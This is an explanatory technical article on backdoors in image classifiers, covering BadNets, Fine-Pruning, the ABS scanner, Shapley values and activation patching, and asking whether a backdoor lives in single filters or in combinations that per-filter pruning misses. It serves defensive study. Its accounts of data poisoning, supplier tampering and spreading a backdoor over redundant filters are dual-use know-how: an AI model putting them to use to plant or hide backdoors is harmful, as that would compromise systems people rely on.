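# Whether a neural-network backdoor sits in single filters or in many acting together, and what this means for pruning

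## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and how does pruning try to remove it?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the trigger can be a sticker, a pair of sunglasses or one bright pixel in a corner. The classifier handles ordinary pictures as its owner expects, but it assigns a picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. A common example is a backdoored traffic-sign detector that classifies a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign.

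Pruning is among the oldest defences against backdoors. The defender switches off some of the network's internal parts, hoping to remove the backdoor while keeping the network's ability to classify ordinary images. Many pruning defences score each part separately and delete those with the worst scores. This can work only if the backdoor sits in parts that can be identified by their individual scores.

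### Filters, feature maps and neurons

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. The computation in between runs through layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it, and in a convolutional network the earlier layers consist of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, numbers that training adjusts. The network slides this block across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a greyscale image $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

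$$a_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

These outputs form a new grid, called the filter's feature map or channel. Its values are high wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter's weights. In the first layer, the patterns are mostly edges and colour contrasts, which *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue of the units in one image network, treats as well known. Deeper filters take the previous layer's feature maps as input instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

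*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first paper on backdoors in image classifiers, attacked a small network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network's first layer has 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights, and each filter produces a map, or channel, of 24 by 24 values. Strictly speaking, each of those 576 values is the output of one neuron. But as Gu and colleagues write, "All neurons in a channel share the same filter", so they detect the same pattern in different places. Researchers therefore tend to treat the whole channel as the unit and call it either a neuron or a filter. When a paper on pruning a convolutional network reports removing a neuron, it usually means that one filter and its entire map were removed.

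### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the labels they wanted the network to produce, and put them in the training set. Then they trained the network as usual. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, so the network learned the link between trigger and label along with everything else.

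One trigger for the digit network was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where every ordinary image in the set is dark. The attack worked for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong one. On images with the trigger, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Their error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and in some cases slightly lower, so a buyer who tested one on ordinary digits would have found nothing wrong.

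A supplier has more freedom than someone who can only add images to a dataset. Training a large network is expensive, so users often send their data and a network design to an outside company and get trained weights back, or download a trained network and adapt it. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user accepts the network if it scores well enough on images she has held back. The supplier may poison the data, change the training settings, or set weights by hand. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, adds malicious code in the training software to these methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which closes a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also lists changes to the network's architecture.

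*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. Documented attacks are rarer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it describes involve a chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-scanning service, but no image classifier with a planted trigger.

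How an attacker inserts the backdoor also affects which filters carry it. If the attacker can only poison the data, the training process determines those filters. A supplier who controls training or edits the weights can try to choose them.

### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target label. Dunnett and colleagues leave out images that belonged to the target class to begin with, since a perfectly honest network would also put those there. With $f$ for the network, $t$ for the target label and $\hat{x}$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added,

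$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test images } x \text{ outside class } t \text{ with } f(\hat{x}) = t}{\text{number of test images outside class } t}$$

An attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) to be high. A defender wants to push ASR towards zero while losing little clean accuracy, but she can measure only clean accuracy because she doesn't have the trigger. Every pruning defence has to work within this limit. Even when ASR is low, the network may still misclassify triggered images by giving them a wrong label other than the target.

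### Where the first backdoors sat

Gu and colleagues visualised the first-layer filters of two backdoored digit-recognition networks, one with a single-pixel trigger and one with a small pattern of pixels as the trigger. In both, they found filters that appeared to recognise only the trigger. They took this as a hint that deeper layers would encode the backdoor sparsely, with only a few units responding to the trigger.

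Gu and colleagues found only partial support for this in their traffic-sign network. The network located signs in photographs taken from a car and classified them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. No first-layer filter seemed specific to the backdoor. Signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles in photographs, and the researchers suggested that the network built up its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, though, they saw three distinct groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not change the activity of the other neurons in that layer.

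Activity alone doesn't show that those neurons cause the misclassification. Gu and colleagues also tested a scenario in which a user retrains the last layers of the backdoored network to read Swedish signs and leaves the convolutional layers unchanged. The backdoor still worked, with accuracy of 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They then multiplied the input weights of the three groups before giving the user the network. At a factor of 100, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%, so the groups cause at least some of the errors. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 59.4%, so the amplified neurons are very likely active on those signs too. Because the experiment amplified all three groups at once, it doesn't show whether one group, or even one filter, would have been enough.

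### The first pruning defence

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg turned these observations into a defence in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task. If the backdoor occupies that capacity, its filters should be idle on ordinary images, and a defender can find idle filters without knowing the trigger. This fitted measurements on a backdoored face-recognition network, where some filters in the last convolutional layer were quiet on ordinary faces and active on faces with the trigger.

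The procedure is short:

1. The defender runs ordinary images through the network and records the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. She ranks the filters and switches off the one with the lowest average.
3. She measures accuracy on ordinary images again, and moves on to the next filter in the ranking.
4. She stops once accuracy has dropped below a limit that she set beforehand.

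This pruning method requires running the network but not training it. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because deeper layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a filter there has a larger effect.

They observed that pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes filters that neither ordinary nor triggered images activate, and neither clean accuracy nor ASR changes. She then removes filters that only the trigger activates, and ASR falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, she starts to remove filters needed to classify ordinary images, and clean accuracy drops. She can't measure ASR, so she uses this drop as her signal to stop, because the backdoor filters should already be gone by then.

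Liu and colleagues tried this on three attacks from 2017, stopping when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

| Task | Trigger | Attacker's aim | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | One chosen person's name | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern in the recording | The next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | Any wrong class of sign | 98% | 35% |

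The traffic-sign figures are on a different scale from the others. That attack had no target label, so Liu and colleagues defined its success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on ordinary signs. An ASR of 35% means that the pruned network was about two-thirds as accurate with the Post-it note as without it. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker, so the attack is easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

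In all three networks, ASR dropped sharply after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer. In a layer of 256 filters, the size of the last convolutional layer in the speech network, that would be about 174 to 210 filters. This doesn't show that the backdoor needed that many, because the defender first removed the filters that were most idle on ordinary images, and many of those were idle on triggered images too. One would expect a sharp drop late in the sequence whether a single filter carried the backdoor or a handful of filters close to each other in the ranking carried it together, so the curve of ASR against filters removed can't separate these cases.

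The full method published by Liu and colleagues follows pruning with fine-tuning, a brief retraining on clean data. Together, the two steps brought ASR to 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone left ASR at 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs. They argue that training on clean images barely changes the weights of filters those images do not activate, so backdoor filters remain largely intact unless pruning removes them first. They added fine-tuning because they had also designed an attack to evade pruning by placing the backdoor in filters that ordinary images use.

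These figures are now historical, but the method is still used as a benchmark. Abad and colleagues found it to be the third most common point of comparison across 183 papers on backdoor defences. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) uses the pruning stage alone, stopping once clean accuracy has fallen by 4 points, to test a new attack on a different kind of network. As a defence, the method is unreliable. Dunnett and colleagues tested the full method, pruning and retraining, on eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. The median ASR afterwards was low, but the backdoor survived in a long tail of cases. None of the other pruning methods they tested, which rank or select filters differently, had a lower median. Against the attack in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), ASR stayed close to 100% until nearly all 512 filters were gone, and by then the network could no longer classify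 ordinary images either. Reese and colleagues list removing a backdoor completely, without harming the network's normal performance, as an unsolved problem.

### Blame, one filter at a time

Pruning is based on the idea that a network has separate parts for the ordinary task and for the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues trace this idea to the BadNets work, and it remains influential. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes removal strategies as often relying on a backdoor concentrated in a few neurons. However, Dunnett and colleagues looked at published data on how much each filter's output changes when the trigger appears, and noted that most filters change at least somewhat and that the filters do not fall into two clusters.

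A better score might fix a blurred boundary, but ranking has a deeper problem because it scores filters only individually, not in pairs or groups. Deleting the top-ranked filters assumes that the backdoor can be attributed to individual filters. If several filters produce the backdoor only in combination, or if each can stand in for another that the defender has removed, it is unclear whether any score for a single filter would find them.

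## What would it mean for one filter, or several together, to cause the backdoor?

A filter can cause a backdoor in two senses. It may be able to set off the backdoor alone, or the backdoor may stop working without it. If only one filter contributes to the backdoor, it is a cause in both senses. If several contribute, any one of them may be a cause in only one sense or in neither.

### Mixing a clean run with a triggered run

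Suppose an analyst has both the network and the trigger. She takes a test image from outside the target class and runs it through the network twice, once as it is and once with the trigger added. Each time she records the output of every filter in one layer. She then runs the clean image again, but overwrites the outputs of some filters, the set $S$, with their outputs from the triggered run. The layer's other filters keep their clean outputs, and the later layers compute an answer from the mixture. She repeats this for all her test images and obtains

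$$v(S) = \text{attack success rate when only the filters in } S \text{ respond to the trigger}$$

Let $N$ be the set of all filters in the layer. Overwriting the whole layer reproduces the triggered run, so $v(N)$ is the ordinary ASR. If shortcut connections bypass the layer, the analyst has to overwrite what passes through them too. With no filters overwritten, $v(\varnothing)$ is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies as the target class, which is close to zero in a good classifier.

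Interpretability researchers call this kind of overwriting activation patching. Pruning is cruder because it sets a filter's output to zero for every image. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zeroing a unit disturbs everything the unit contributes to, while patching changes only what differs between the two inputs. If a filter responds to both the trigger and stop signs, $v$ captures only the filter's part in the backdoor, but pruning the filter would also reduce accuracy on clean images.

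The stimulation test starts from a clean run and lets one filter $i$ respond to the trigger. The removal test starts from a triggered run and returns that filter to its clean output. Their effects are

$$\text{stimulation: } v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

A filter is sufficient if its stimulation effect is about as large as the full ASR, and necessary if its removal effect is about that large. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the same two tests to language models and interprets them the same way.

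Both tests use an extreme background, in which either none or all of the other filters respond to the trigger. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, averages over every background. For a layer of $n$ filters it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Equivalently, the analyst switches the filters to their triggered outputs one at a time, in a random order. Each filter gets credit for the change in ASR when it is switched, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

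The last quantity concerns two filters, $i$ and $j$. Their pairwise interaction is

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two filters is zero if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, positive if the combined effect is larger, and negative if it is smaller because the filters are redundant.

### Four small backdoors

In the simplest examples, the backdoor works either on every image or on none, so $v(S)$ is always 1 or 0. The table gives the results for the filters that take part. All other filters in the layer score zero on every measure.

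| Filters that must respond to the trigger | Stimulation effect | Removal effect | Shapley value | Pairwise interaction | Deletions that stop the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| Any six of ten | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |

Two filters are redundant when either is enough on its own to cause the backdoor. Stimulating one sets the backdoor off, but removing one does not stop it, because the other remains. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates redundancy with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so a test that takes away one rock at a time suggests that neither rock broke it.

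In the pure case of joint dependence, the backdoor needs both filters, and the results are reversed. Stimulating one filter does nothing while the other stays at its clean output, but removing either one stops the backdoor. A defender who only stimulated filters one at a time would find none suspicious, even though deleting either of the two would disable the backdoor.

In the last case, the backdoor works if at least six of ten filters respond. Stimulating one filter is not enough to trigger it, and removing one leaves nine, which is still enough, so both tests give zero for all ten. If the filters are added in random order, a filter activates the backdoor only when exactly five others come before it. This happens one time in ten, so each filter's Shapley value is 0.1. The backdoor still works perfectly after four filters are deleted, but deleting a fifth stops it.

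Evidence of the simpler patterns in a trained network comes from a language model without a backdoor. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it predicted which person's name completes a sentence. They labelled a connection AND if only removal detected it, OR if only restoration (their counterpart of stimulation) did, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same unit. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing a second ADDER connection added considerably more. The sorting guarantees part of this result, since the OR group contains only connections that removal had missed, so the comparison between one and two removals is more informative.

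Mueller recommends using both kinds of test, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, and Chen and colleagues combine them in a single search. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combination, which would detect the filters in the first three rows of the table but none of the ten in the last row. Mueller acknowledges that searching over sets of components may be necessary.

The same backdoor can fall into different rows at different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy language model in which a late neuron completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The neuron needs information about both words, which reaches it by separate routes. Restoring only one route doesn't recover the completion, but restoring the neuron's output does, because that output combines the two. In an image classifier, two filters that are jointly necessary in one layer could likewise feed a single sufficient filter in the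 next. At the network's output, the score for the target label is always sufficient, so a claim that one unit carries the backdoor means little unless it specifies the layer.

### When sharing the work protects a backdoor

A backdoor that needs every one of several filters is easier to prune than one that needs a single filter, even if the defender has no good ranking of the filters, as the third row of the table shows. Suppose a backdoor needs all ten of its filters, in a layer of 512, and a defender deletes 51 filters at random. She has about a 65% chance of deleting at least one of the ten, which is enough to stop the backdoor. If the backdoor depended on a single filter, her chance of stopping it would be only 10%.

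The same random deletion stops a six-of-ten backdoor fewer than two times in a thousand, because the backdoor has four spare filters and the deletion has to hit at least five of the ten. In general, if a backdoor needs any $k$ of $m$ filters, stopping it takes $m-k+1$ deletions. Stimulating one filter has an effect only if $k=1$, and removing one has an effect only if $k=m$. For values of $k$ in between, neither test shows an effect, and the smallest such case is two of three.

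Redundancy lets the backdoor survive deletions and makes individual filters hard to find with the removal test, while joint dependence makes them hard to find with the stimulation test. If any one of ten filters can set off the backdoor, the backdoor survives nine deletions, but each filter is easy to find by stimulation. Requiring more of the filters to act together makes them harder to find this way, but the backdoor then survives fewer deletions.

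A six-of-ten rule can arise from simple addition. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 5.5 points without the trigger, and each of ten filters adds one point to the target's logit when the trigger is present. Any six of the filters, but no fewer, are then enough to change the answer. ASR records only whether the answer changed, so both single-filter tests give zero. An analyst who measured the target's logit instead would see it rise by one point when she stimulated a filter and fall by one point when she removed it.

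This matters because addition seems to be common. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER connections contributed more to the model's output than the other two types. Mueller notes that when several components of a network produce the same effect, their contributions often add up, which makes each one detectable. So some of the zeros in the table come from the choice of measurement. Switching to logits turns each zero into a tenth of the total effect, which the analyst still has to distinguish from ordinary variation between filters.

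Logits don't always reveal a cause. Mueller also describes a unit whose response levels off, so that a second input adds almost nothing once the first is active. Removing either input alone then has little effect, even on a continuous measure. Backup components, which take over when another component fails, can hide a cause in a similar way, though usually only in part. In one language-model experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible.

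Averaging over images can also mislead. Suppose filter A alone sets off the backdoor on half the images and filter B alone on the other half. Each has an average stimulation effect of 0.5 and an average removal effect of 0.5, and their interaction is zero. Two filters that each contributed half of the effect on every image would give the same averages. An analyst can tell the two cases apart only by looking at individual images.

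### What the Shapley value can and cannot settle

In a layer of 512 filters with a six-of-ten backdoor, the ten have a Shapley value of 0.1 and the other 502 have zero. Ranking by Shapley value therefore puts these ten at the top, whereas both single-filter tests gave a 512-way tie. The value also has a theoretical justification, because it is the only formula that satisfies all four conditions listed in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020). A unit that never affects the result gets zero, interchangeable units get equal values, the values for a weighted sum of two measures are the same weighted sum of the values for each, and the values add up to the total effect, which for a backdoor is $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.

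Shapley values can also be estimated in large networks. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated them for the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. It used ordinary accuracy as $v$ and removed each filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect.

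However, the value is a single number, so it can be the same for different backdoors. It is 0.5 for each of two filters both when either one is enough to trigger the backdoor and when the backdoor needs both, although stopping it takes two deletions in the first case and one in the second. The sign of the pairwise interaction distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't help when the backdoor needs any six of ten filters, because any two are still four short.

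Averaging the interaction over all backgrounds, as an older index from game theory does, doesn't help either. When exactly four of the other filters are active, adding the pair brings the total to six, and the interaction is +1. When five are active, either member of the pair is enough alone, and the interaction is −1. These cancel exactly in the average. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found the same zero for majority votes, where the result depends on whether at least half the members are present. Their own index weights the backgrounds differently and gives every pair an equal positive share, which is 1/45 for six of ten.

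Every ranking, however good its scores, is also limited because the best single filter to delete may not belong to the best pair. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, give the example of a layer where the best single deletion is filter 5 and the best pair is filters 2 and 7. No fixed order can produce both. They also scored how closely several rankings matched the best sets of up to five filters to delete from a small digit-recognition network while preserving accuracy, with 1 being a perfect match.

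| Ranking | Layer of 10 filters | Layer of 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one filter at a time | 0.916 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value, estimated from random orders | 0.918 | 0.372 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.944 | not computed |
| Best possible ranking | 1 | 0.74 |

Testing filters one at a time was almost as good as the exact Shapley value in the smaller layer, but it did much worse in the larger one. Adamczewski and colleagues suspect that larger layers contain more redundancy and correlation. But the estimated Shapley value did only slightly better in the larger layer, and even the best possible ranking fell well short of 1.

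The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation, because the number of sets doubles with each additional filter. Ancona and colleagues put the limit for exact computation at 15 to 20 units. Beyond that, researchers average over a sample of random orders. Adamczewski and colleagues used five to ten orders for each layer in their larger experiments. That may be enough when many filters each affect accuracy gradually, but with an all-or-nothing backdoor, each order gives credit to exactly one filter. If a backdoor needs any six of ten filters, the defender must remove five to stop it, and five orders would identify five different filters only 30% of the time.

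### The cross terms in classical pruning

The problem of scoring parts separately is older than backdoors. Around 1990, researchers pruned networks to make them smaller, and they wanted to know how much the error $E$ on the training data would rise if they deleted certain weights. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, approximated the rise with a Taylor series, which predicts how a function changes near a point from its derivatives there. If the weights change by amounts $\delta_i$, then

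$$\Delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$, and the $h_{ij}$ are the error's second derivatives, which make up the Hessian matrix. After training converges, the slopes are about zero, so the first sum disappears. The last sum contains the cross terms, which describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on another. Le Cun and colleagues dropped these terms. Their network had about 2,600 adjustable parameters, so the full Hessian would have had about 6.5 million entries. Deleting weight $w_i$ means setting $\delta_i=-w_i$, so its score is $\tfrac12 h_{ii}w_i^2$. The predicted increase in error from deleting several weights is then the sum of their scores.

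Le Cun and colleagues checked this prediction on a network that read handwritten digits. It agreed well with the actual error until they had deleted about 800 of the network's weights, roughly 30%, and then the two diverged. They attributed the divergence partly to the missing cross terms, whose share of the total grows with the number of deletions, and partly to terms beyond second order.

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork kept the cross terms in a method they called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They reported that the Hessian was "strongly non-diagonal" in every problem they had studied, with many cross terms as large as the terms that Le Cun and colleagues had kept. In one example, a network of nine weights had learned exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Damage removed a weight, and no amount of retraining could correct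 the resulting errors. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight and adjusted the others to compensate, and the network still made no errors.

Even so, Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one weight at a time. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, object that each choice ignores which other weights will also go. When weights $i$ and $j$ both go, the predicted rise in error is

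$$\tfrac12 h_{ii}w_i^2 + \tfrac12 h_{jj}w_j^2 + h_{ij}w_iw_j$$

The last term can be negative, in which case the two deletions partly cancel each other's damage. Yu and colleagues therefore search for sets of weights that do little damage when deleted together. More recently, *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) builds on Optimal Brain Surgeon to prune networks with feedback connections.

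The pairwise interaction of two filters is the same kind of cross term. Dhamdhere and colleagues make the link precise by letting each filter $i$ respond with probability $x_i$, which turns the expected value of $v$ into a polynomial. For two filters,

$$\text{both needed: } x_1x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{either enough: } x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

The slope in $x_1$ is the first filter's stimulation effect where both probabilities are 0, and its removal effect where both are 1. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is the pairwise interaction, which is +1 for the first backdoor and −1 for the second. An analyst who measures slopes at only one of these points will miss one of the backdoors entirely, but this coefficient would reveal it.

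Pairwise terms cannot describe a backdoor that needs at least six of ten filters to respond. If each filter responds independently with the same small probability $x$, the backdoor works with probability about $210x^6$, since there are 210 ways to choose six filters from ten. Every term below the sixth order is zero. If we expand instead around the case where all ten respond, the first effect appears at the fifth order. A second-order method would therefore predict no change in ASR from deleting any number of these filters.

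Classical pruning also estimates a different quantity, because its $E$ is the error on ordinary data. Even with a perfect set of cross terms, a defender would learn only which filters can be removed without hurting the ordinary task, and those filters may or may not carry the backdoor.

### Estimating $v$ without the trigger

Mueller points out that testing every combination of components is intractable. In a layer of 512 filters there are nearly 290 billion sets of five, and only 252 of them would stop a given six-of-ten backdoor. But an analyst with the trigger could put the filters in a random order and use binary search to find the point where the backdoor starts to work, which takes nine measurements of $v$. The filter at that point is one of the ten. Finding five different filters this way, with a new random order each time, would take about 58 measurements on average. This assumes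 an all-or-nothing backdoor, and a noisy one would take more measurements.

The main obstacle for a defender is therefore that she doesn't have the trigger, so she cannot record the triggered outputs that $v$ is built from. She can instead reconstruct a trigger from the network, as *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) does before computing Shapley values. But this gives her $v$ for the reconstructed trigger, which may produce the target label through different filters than the real one. She can also raise a filter's output artificially, as stimulation-based scanners do, but then she has to guess how far the real trigger would raise it. If she raises one filter at a time, she measures each filter's effect only when all the others have clean outputs.

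She can also rank filters by how inactive they are on clean images, as Liu and colleagues did. This avoids $v$, but she can't tell when she has deleted enough filters. Suppose the ten filters of a six-of-ten backdoor contribute nothing on clean images. ASR is still 100% after she deletes four of them and drops to zero after the fifth, but clean accuracy stays the same throughout.

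## What is the evidence that one filter can set off a backdoor alone?

Most of the evidence comes from Artificial Brain Stimulation, a scanner that sets one neuron's output directly and records how each class's score changes. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe it in *ABS*. (Yingqi Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of *Fine-Pruning*.) They assume that stimulating a single inner neuron in a backdoored network is enough to raise the target label's score. This "one-neuron assumption" held for every backdoored network they studied, though they warned that it might fail against more advanced attacks.

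### Why one neuron might be enough

The argument for the assumption starts with the trigger, which is always the same and is the only difference between a poisoned copy of a picture and the original. Training therefore picks it up as a strong feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues expect "one or a set of inner neurons" to represent this feature, and they call such neurons compromised.

If we treat the output of each neuron in a layer as one coordinate, every image becomes a point. The points that the network assigns to an ordinary class tend to form local regions, because an image's neighbours usually belong to the same class. But a backdoor's trigger works on images of every class, so the region that leads to the target label must extend across the whole space.

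Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, α and β. Before the attack, the target class occupies a hill in one part of the plane. After the attack, there is also a sharp ridge where α is about 70, whatever the value of β. A clean image might sit at α = 20 and β = 0. If the analyst keeps β fixed and raises α, she reaches the ridge. She would also reach it from any other clean image, so one image per class is enough for the scan.

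The picture assumes that the ridge lies across the axis of a single neuron, but this doesn't follow from the trigger working on every image. Suppose the network chooses the target label whenever α is about 70 and β is about 40, whatever the other neurons do. This region also extends across the whole space, but in the directions of the other neurons. An analyst who starts at β = 0 and changes only α never reaches it. The first step of the argument allowed for a set of neurons, and the geometry doesn't show that one is enough.

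A second gap makes ABS more widely useful as a detector but weaker as evidence for its own assumption. The stimulation test defined earlier sets a filter to the output it has when the trigger is present. ABS doesn't have the trigger, so it tries a range of outputs, which can go higher than the trigger would produce because the usual activation function has no upper limit. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\max(0,\ \alpha+\beta-100)$, and the trigger raises both α and β from 0 to 70. The result is 40 with both and 0 with either one alone, so the backdoor needs both. But raising α alone to 140 also gives 40. ABS could therefore flag α as compromised even though α is not a sufficient filter at any level that the trigger produces.

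The same applies to the additive six-of-ten backdoor described earlier. If a filter's contribution grows in proportion to its output, raising one filter to six times its triggered level changes the answer. Stimulating one filter without limit would fail to set off the backdoor only if the backdoor also required other filters to be active. For example, if the next layer passed on the smaller of α and β, no value of α would have any effect while β stayed at zero.

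### How the scan works

ABS therefore needs a second stage to check whether an image could produce the activation that the first stage found. The full procedure has four steps.

1. The defender runs one clean image per class through the network. For each inner neuron, she keeps the other neurons in its layer at their clean outputs, varies the neuron's own output, and records the score of every class.
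2. She ranks the neurons by how strongly and selectively they raise one class, and keeps the top ten.
3. For each of the ten, she searches for a small patch that activates the neuron strongly when added to an image. The search uses 30% of her images.
4. She adds the patch to the remaining images and measures how many the network now assigns to the suspected target label.

The ranking in the second step is a per-filter score in the strict sense. Write $Z_t(x)$ for the score of class $t$ on image $x$, and $Z_t(x;a)$ for the same score after the neuron's output is set to $a$. The neuron's elevation of class $t$ is

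$$e_t=\min_{x\notin t}\Big(\max_a Z_t(x;a)-Z_t(x)\Big)$$

The minimum is taken over clean images from other classes, because a backdoor neuron should raise the target class's output on all of them, while an ordinary neuron may do so on only a few. The neuron's final score is its largest elevation minus its second largest, which screens out neurons that represent a feature shared by two classes. In one network, Liu and colleagues found an ordinary neuron that raised the outputs of two classes by similar amounts, while a compromised neuron raised only one.

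The function $Z_t(x;a)$ consists of straight segments, so a program could compute it exactly. But the number of segments can grow as $N^k$ for $k$ further layers of $N$ neurons, and the exact computation took hours on a large network. ABS instead samples values of $a$, adding more wherever the samples don't lie on a line. A complete scan took about two minutes for the network that was quickest to scan and about five hours for a face-recognition network with 2,622 classes.

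The patch search tries to maximise the candidate neuron's activation while minimising changes in the other neurons of the same layer and keeping the patch small. Liu and colleagues argue that this separates compromised neurons from ordinary ones because the same part of the image drives several ordinary neurons, so no patch can change one without changing the others. In a digit-recognition network, a compromised and an ordinary neuron had similar stimulation curves, but over all the inputs, including those with the trigger, the compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4 and the ordinary one's only 1.8, which was too low to raise the target's score.

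### What the scan found

The main test used 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones, across seven network designs and six datasets. Liu and colleagues trained 170 of the backdoored networks themselves and took seven from earlier work, including the three BadNets traffic-sign detectors. Their own nine triggers were five patches, two faint patterns spread over the picture, and two Instagram photo filters. For the patches and photo filters, they usually poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data.

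The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of the remaining images for every combination of network and trigger except a BadNets detector with the bomb sticker, where they worked on 77%. On clean networks the highest rate was usually much lower, between 5% and 65%, but it reached 80% for two designs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These rates are coarse because a CIFAR-10 scan uses one image per class and 30% of the images go into building the patch, which leaves about seven for testing.

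In the 80% cases, some of the patches resembled antlers and made the networks classify other pictures as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned a natural feature that works much like a trigger. A patch built from one neuron can therefore make a network misclassify most images even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

ABS usually found more than one compromised neuron per network, with averages ranging from 2.0 to 8.0. The table shows six of the twelve combinations of dataset and design. "Other candidates" are the neurons in the top ten that did not count as compromised. The increase in activation is relative to the neuron's output before the patch, so 5 means the output rose by five times its original value.

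| Task and network | Compromised neurons, average | Increase in activation: other candidates | Increase in activation: compromised | Highest class score with patch: other candidates | Highest class score with patch: compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 5.3 | 7.6 | 102 | 17.8 | 113.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 3.7 | 1.38 | 5.15 | 6.46 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG16 | 2.0 | 36.6 | 245.6 | 3.76 | 43.6 |
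| Faces, VGG16 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 4.3 | 25.4 |
| Age from a portrait | 7.0 | 8.2 | 20.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
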